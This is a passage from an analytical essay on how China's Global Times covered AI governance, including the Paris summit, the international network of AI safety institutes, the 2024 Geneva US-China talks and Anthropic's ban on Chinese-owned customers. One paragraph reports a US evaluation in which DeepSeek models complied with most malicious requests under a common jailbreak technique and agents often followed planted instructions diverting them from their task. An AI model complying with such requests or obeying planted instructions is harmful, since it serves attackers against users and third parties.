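The newspaper was blunter. Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025) quotes Guo's reply, reports that the US and Britain had not signed, and ends with an expert, Shen Yi, who called hegemony the primary barrier to the advancement of AI. The newspaper had also left the accusation to an expert in its Bletchley coverage.

Shen now complained about division rather than exclusion, because "small circle" no longer described the summit. China had signed alongside France, Germany and India, while Britain and the United States, the two governments that had most annoyed the paper in 2023, had not. Vance's warning still gave the old charge some support, because he was asking other countries to shun China. But hegemony does not explain Britain's refusal well. A British spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global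 governance and did not sufficiently address national security, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to diversity and the environment.

If global rules can't work without China, the Paris declaration can hardly work without the US, which didn't sign it and which had half the world's large language models by a count the Global Times printed in 2023. China also gave up little by signing. CSIS describes the declaration as very short, with few concrete actions, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The signature is good evidence that China wanted to be included, but weak evidence that it would accept rules that constrained it.

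China was also promoting its own forum, as Shen had predicted in October 2023. The Chinese edition's July 2025 editorial celebrated the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The editorial cited an International Monetary Fund AI readiness index, on which rich countries scored 0.68, emerging economies 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32. This was a stronger argument about legitimacy than those in the Bletchley coverage, because it concerned countries with much less power than China. By the paper's own figure, though, the Shanghai guests came from just over 40 countries and international organisations, while Paris had drawn participants from more than 100 countries.

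### The safety institutes

The charge of exclusion has more substance for the institutes that test AI models for governments. Britain and the US announced theirs at Bletchley. In November 2024 the US hosted a meeting in San Francisco to launch an international network of these institutes. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the US. China was not a member, though individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. An English-language search found no Global Times article on the launch.

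It is unclear why China was absent. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports private speculation that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, that Chinese bureaucracy had been slow, and that officials feared founding an institute and then not being invited. China had no official institute to send, although two prominent Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, had publicly called for one in July. Still, China's absence fits badly with the promise governments made at Bletchley to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on the safety of advanced AI, since China is one of the two leading AI powers.

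Some Chinese delegates in Paris thought the exclusion was deliberate. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes their view that the network of safety institutes was standardising the testing of AI models within the West, and so creating a de facto regulatory system without China. The network includes non-Western countries such as Kenya and Singapore, and its tests are not laws, but tests can affect which companies get to sell their AI. The American institute has since agreed to help evaluate AI during federal procurement, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it.

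China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared just before the Paris summit. It is a consortium of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said in Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025) that China had built a network with government support, rather than a single institute, so that everyone could take part. DigiChina found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a formal government office. Its unclear status could make it an awkward partner even for government institutes that wanted to work with it.

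CnAISDA hosted an official side event in Paris on 11 February, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance in *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). The Global Times preview gave the event's title, "Progress in AI Technology and its Application", but did not name the association. Its readers learned that China would present its progress in AI, but not that it now had a counterpart to the Western institutes.

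The Western institutes were changing too. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US replaced its own AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by the time Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* in October 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the agency's present tasks, which include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. An agency with those tasks would struggle to persuade Beijing that it was a neutral partner in safety research.

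CAISI was already responsible for assessing adversaries when it published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Software agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

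These are ordinary safety findings that would matter as much to a Chinese user as to an American one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests covered one Chinese company, so they can't support a conclusion about foreign AI in general. Searches in English and Chinese found no Global Times article on the evaluation. CAISI has continued to test Chinese models, and in April 2026 it judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier.

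## The charge that American warnings about Chinese AI are insincere

The Global Times also argued that Americans who warn about Chinese AI have other motives. When American and Chinese officials met in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, it accused Washington of hypocrisy for talking while restricting China's access to the technology, and dismissed the threat from Chinese AI as "baseless". When Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, barred Chinese-owned customers in September 2025, citing national security, the paper's Chinese edition headlined the news "commercial hype". The paper did not object to warnings about AI in general, since its November 2023 editorial had accepted that the technology is risky.

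Hypocrisy, falsehood and self-interest are separate charges, and each needs its own evidence. To show hypocrisy, the Global Times had to find a gap between what the US government professes and what it does. To show that the threat is false, it needed facts about China, such as how the Chinese army uses AI and whether American technology would help. To show that a company warns out of self-interest, it needed to show what the company gains, though the warning could still be true.

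The Global Times had weak evidence of hypocrisy, and "baseless" was much too strong a word. It had a better case that Anthropic stood to gain from its warnings, although the ban also cost the company money.

### The Geneva talks

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to have government experts discuss the dangers of advanced AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They reached no agreement, and each side published its own account. In the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), Watson said that the US had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Keaten and Chan noted in their Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024), that she did not specify the kind of misuse.

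In its readout, the Chinese Foreign Ministry called for the United Nations to lead in governing AI and said both sides recognised that the technology brings both opportunities and risks. It criticised the United States only once, saying that China had expressed "a stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure, in Geopolitechs' translation. *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), a CGTN report on the Chinese government's website, uses "solemn position" instead.

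On the evening of 15 May, the Global Times published a news report on the talks and, nineteen minutes later, its Observer commentary on American hypocrisy. The news report, *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), repeats most of the readout and then cites Chinese experts.

| Subject | Foreign Ministry readout | Global Times news report | Global Times commentary |
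|---|---|---|---|
| US restrictions | A "stern stance" against them | Repeats the readout; one expert says the US is protecting its own advantage | "Hypocritical behavior" while holding talks |
| Military threat from China | No comment | Quotes a US official's concern | "Baseless"; one expert calls it "unfounded" |
| American motives | No comment | "Malicious intent", a view credited to unnamed experts | "Pathological mind-set"; Biden's wish to look capable before an election |

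The ministry therefore objected to what the US was doing, and the Global Times added the claims about what Americans believe and want. The ministry's officials may have agreed with some of those claims, but they had reason not to insult people they had just met.

### Talking while restricting

The commentary's main evidence of hypocrisy is a US official's remark to reporters, on the Friday before the talks, that the meeting would not focus on "promoting any form of technical collaboration". According to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), the same sentence continued that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". The commentary omits this second half, which undermines the charge because the US kept restrictions it had openly said it would keep.

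A country can also restrict a rival and talk to it without being inconsistent, since rivals need talks about risk more than countries that trust each other do. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* quotes another remark from the briefing, that intense competition "requires intense diplomacy" to lower the risk of miscalculation and unintended conflict.

The Global Times could have made a better case from Watson's statement that the US wanted AI to benefit "developing and developed countries alike". China calls itself a developing country, yet American rules stopped it from buying the best AI chips. Washington could reply that it makes an exception for military rivals, but that exception covers the more than a billion people who live in China.

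Xin Qiang, the Fudan University academic in the commentary, said that the US was ahead of everyone in turning AI into weapons. Semafor's *China and US hold AI talks in Geneva this week* gives this some support. It describes the US as developing military AI as fast as China or faster, and mentions an Air Force exercise with an AI-piloted fighter jet. Washington's complaint was that China's use of AI endangered American and allied security. This was narrower than a condemnation of all military AI, which would have made its own military AI work plainly hypocritical.

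The US had also proposed limits that would bind its own forces. Martina and Hunnicutt reported for Reuters, in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, that the State Department was pressing China and Russia to match an American declaration that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. Breaking Defense reported that some 53 countries, not including China, had joined an American initiative on responsible military AI.

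### Whether the threat is baseless

The US official told reporters that China was quickly adopting AI in its civilian, military and national security sectors, often in ways that made the US and its allies less safe. Nextgov reported that Washington had tightened its chip rules several times because it feared China would adapt Nvidia's chips for military use.

The Global Times news report quotes the official's remark at some length. The commentary shortens it to a claim that China's AI development undermines American and allied security, and calls that claim baseless. The commentary does not mention the military argument until Xin denies it.

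Xin's denial rests on the American lead, but a second-best army can still be dangerous. Later reporting gives the American concern some basis. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), the Wall Street Journal found that a wide range of companies were helping the Chinese army adopt AI, including to design underwater drones and make decisions in combat. Most large armies are probably trying something similar, so this doesn't prove that China plans to attack anyone, or that chip controls are a good response. American officials made the concern easier to dismiss by giving so few details in public.

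The commentary also contradicts itself about whether Americans are sincere. It calls talk of a China threat "propaganda", which suggests that Americans spread it without caring whether it is true, but in the same sentence it blames a "pathological mind-set", which suggests that they believe it. Some officials may be cynical and others deluded, but the paper gives no evidence about either group.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

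Anthropic had already refused to sell its services in China when, on 4 September 2025, it extended the ban to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars a company from using Anthropic's services if firms from an unsupported region own more than half of it, directly or indirectly. Russia, Iran and North Korea are also unsupported.

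Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees want. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore might therefore build something with Claude that ended up serving the Chinese army. Anthropic also worried that Chinese firms could use distillation (training their own models on the outputs of a better one) to "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the US and its allies. So Anthropic openly gave a commercial reason, though it also presented competition with China as a matter of national security.

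In the same announcement Anthropic called for strong export controls, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had supported for months. In an essay that an online forum reposted as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that DeepSeek's success made chip controls "even more existentially important". He also thought many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership in AI were "greatly overstated". Someone trying only to frighten people about China would be unlikely to play down that threat, though doing so might reassure Anthropic's investors.

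Anthropic does stand to gain from such policies. Chip controls hold back some of its competitors, and the ban makes distillation harder. A reputation for guarding national security may also help it win government contracts. But an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost it revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. The figure is Anthropic's own, and a large sacrifice makes the company look principled. Still, *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025) reported for Bloomberg that the company understood some of this business would go to rivals. No other major American AI company had publicly imposed such a ban, so Anthropic's competitors could still sell to the customers it was turning away.

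Warnings can also damage a company that makes them. In June 2026 Washington barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports critics' view that the company's frequent talk of danger helped cause the ban.

Tarun Chhabra, who co-led the US delegation in Geneva and was speaking for Anthropic by December 2025, was involved in both disputes. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic's money probably doesn't explain his views, because he had served an administration that restricted chip sales before he spoke for the company. A critic could still see his move as proof that such warnings are profitable.

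### "Commercial hype"

The Chinese edition's report of 6 September is headlined 商业炒作 ("commercial hype"), with an exclamation mark, but most of the article is ordinary news. Global Times reporter Li Meng gives Anthropic's reasons for the ban, including the military ones, as well as the ban's expected cost and Amodei's support for export controls. An English-language search found no article about the ban in the English edition.

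The headline's accusation comes from the article's only analyst, Xiang Ligang, who had told the paper in 2023 that chip controls would have little effect on China. Xiang said that Anthropic was deliberately stirring up publicity and that the ban would achieve nothing of substance. He argued that progress in AI also requires chips, data, storage, communications and devices. Anthropic doesn't provide all of these, so in his view it flatters itself by assuming that Chinese firms depend on it.

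This is a poor argument, because a customer can depend on a supplier that does only one thing well. Airlines depend on engine makers that can't build a whole aeroplane. Xiang did not explain why a company seeking publicity would pay hundreds of millions of dollars for it, a cost mentioned earlier in the same article. Anthropic may have thought the attention was worth that much, but Xiang offered no evidence of this. He also did not say whether Claude could help the Chinese army, which was the point of the warning.

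Xiang's suspicion is common in China. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (ChinaTalk, 2026), Irene Zhang writes that analysts in Beijing use balance sheets and polls to explain what American executives and politicians do. She thinks they often miss how strongly Americans believe what they say. When she told a Chinese acquaintance who works around AI that Amodei supports export controls because he wants democracies to dominate a powerful technology, he could hardly believe that there was nothing more to it. Zhang does not claim that business plays no part, and Amodei could both believe in the danger and profit from warning about it.

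### Official and state-media replies

On 5 September 2025, an AFP reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about the ban. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun began his answer with "I'm not familiar with the specifics" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 5, 2025*, 2025). He then repeated the ministry's standard objection to politicising trade and technology, and added that such practices do "no one good".

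The Chinese edition printed Guo's general objection but left out his opening remark, which makes the objection look like a judgement on Anthropic's policy. CGTN, the state broadcaster, kept the remark in *U.S. AI startup Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*. Guo may have been avoiding the question, since he used the same words that day to object to possible Mexican tariffs. Either way, he did not call the ban hype or say that the security risk was imaginary.

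Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, was more direct. On 13 September, Liang and Hu (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry* that Anthropic had "falsely" accused foreign entities of using American technology for their armies and intelligence services. They gave no evidence for this. They agreed with Xiang that the ban would not hold China back, citing Reddit comments and the good rankings of Chinese open models.

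However, Liang and Hu saw Anthropic's motives differently. They left open whether the company had acted by itself or under political pressure, and described the ban as a business mistake that would make it lose revenue and experience in a huge market. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ban was clever marketing. They also repeated a rebuke from Nvidia, which had told American firms not to "tell tall tales" after Anthropic accused China of smuggling chips. Nvidia loses sales because of export controls, so anyone who discounts Anthropic's warning as self-interested should discount Nvidia's rebuke as well.

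### Whether Chinese firms needed Claude

Xiang was mostly right that China's AI industry did not depend on Claude. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked at international firms in China for 15 years, told AFP that the ban's immediate commercial effect might be modest because Chinese groups were already choosing domestic AI. A month later, analysts still expected a limited impact on Chinese AI development, according to KrASIA's *Anthropic's China ban seen as low impact* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* also expected Chinese companies to rely on domestic models for the time being. It suggested that the ban might start to matter if training runs on advanced chips such as Nvidia's grew far beyond what Chinese hardware could support.

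But some Chinese-owned firms clearly valued Claude. If Anthropic's estimate is even roughly right, the customers it was about to lose had been spending hundreds of millions of dollars, though the figure also covers other countries.

Xiang's prediction that the ban would have no real effect was also too sweeping. In November 2025 Trae, a ByteDance-backed coding app, stopped offering Claude because of the ban. KrASIA's *ByteDance app drops Anthropic's Claude models* (2025) reports that Trae planned to rely on models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek instead. Trae could manage without Claude, but two of the three replacement suppliers were American. According to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*, some Chinese firms were still using Claude in 2026. This suggests that firms could get around the ban and that Claude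 was still worth using.

State media kept up the argument in 2026. In September, a Global Times editorial called an essay by Amodei on slowing down AI a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry replied that all parties should work together on AI (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). In March, however, after Anthropic lost its US government business in a dispute over military uses of its models, a China Daily article credited the company with a "principled stance" (available from the Fudan Development Institute as *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*).
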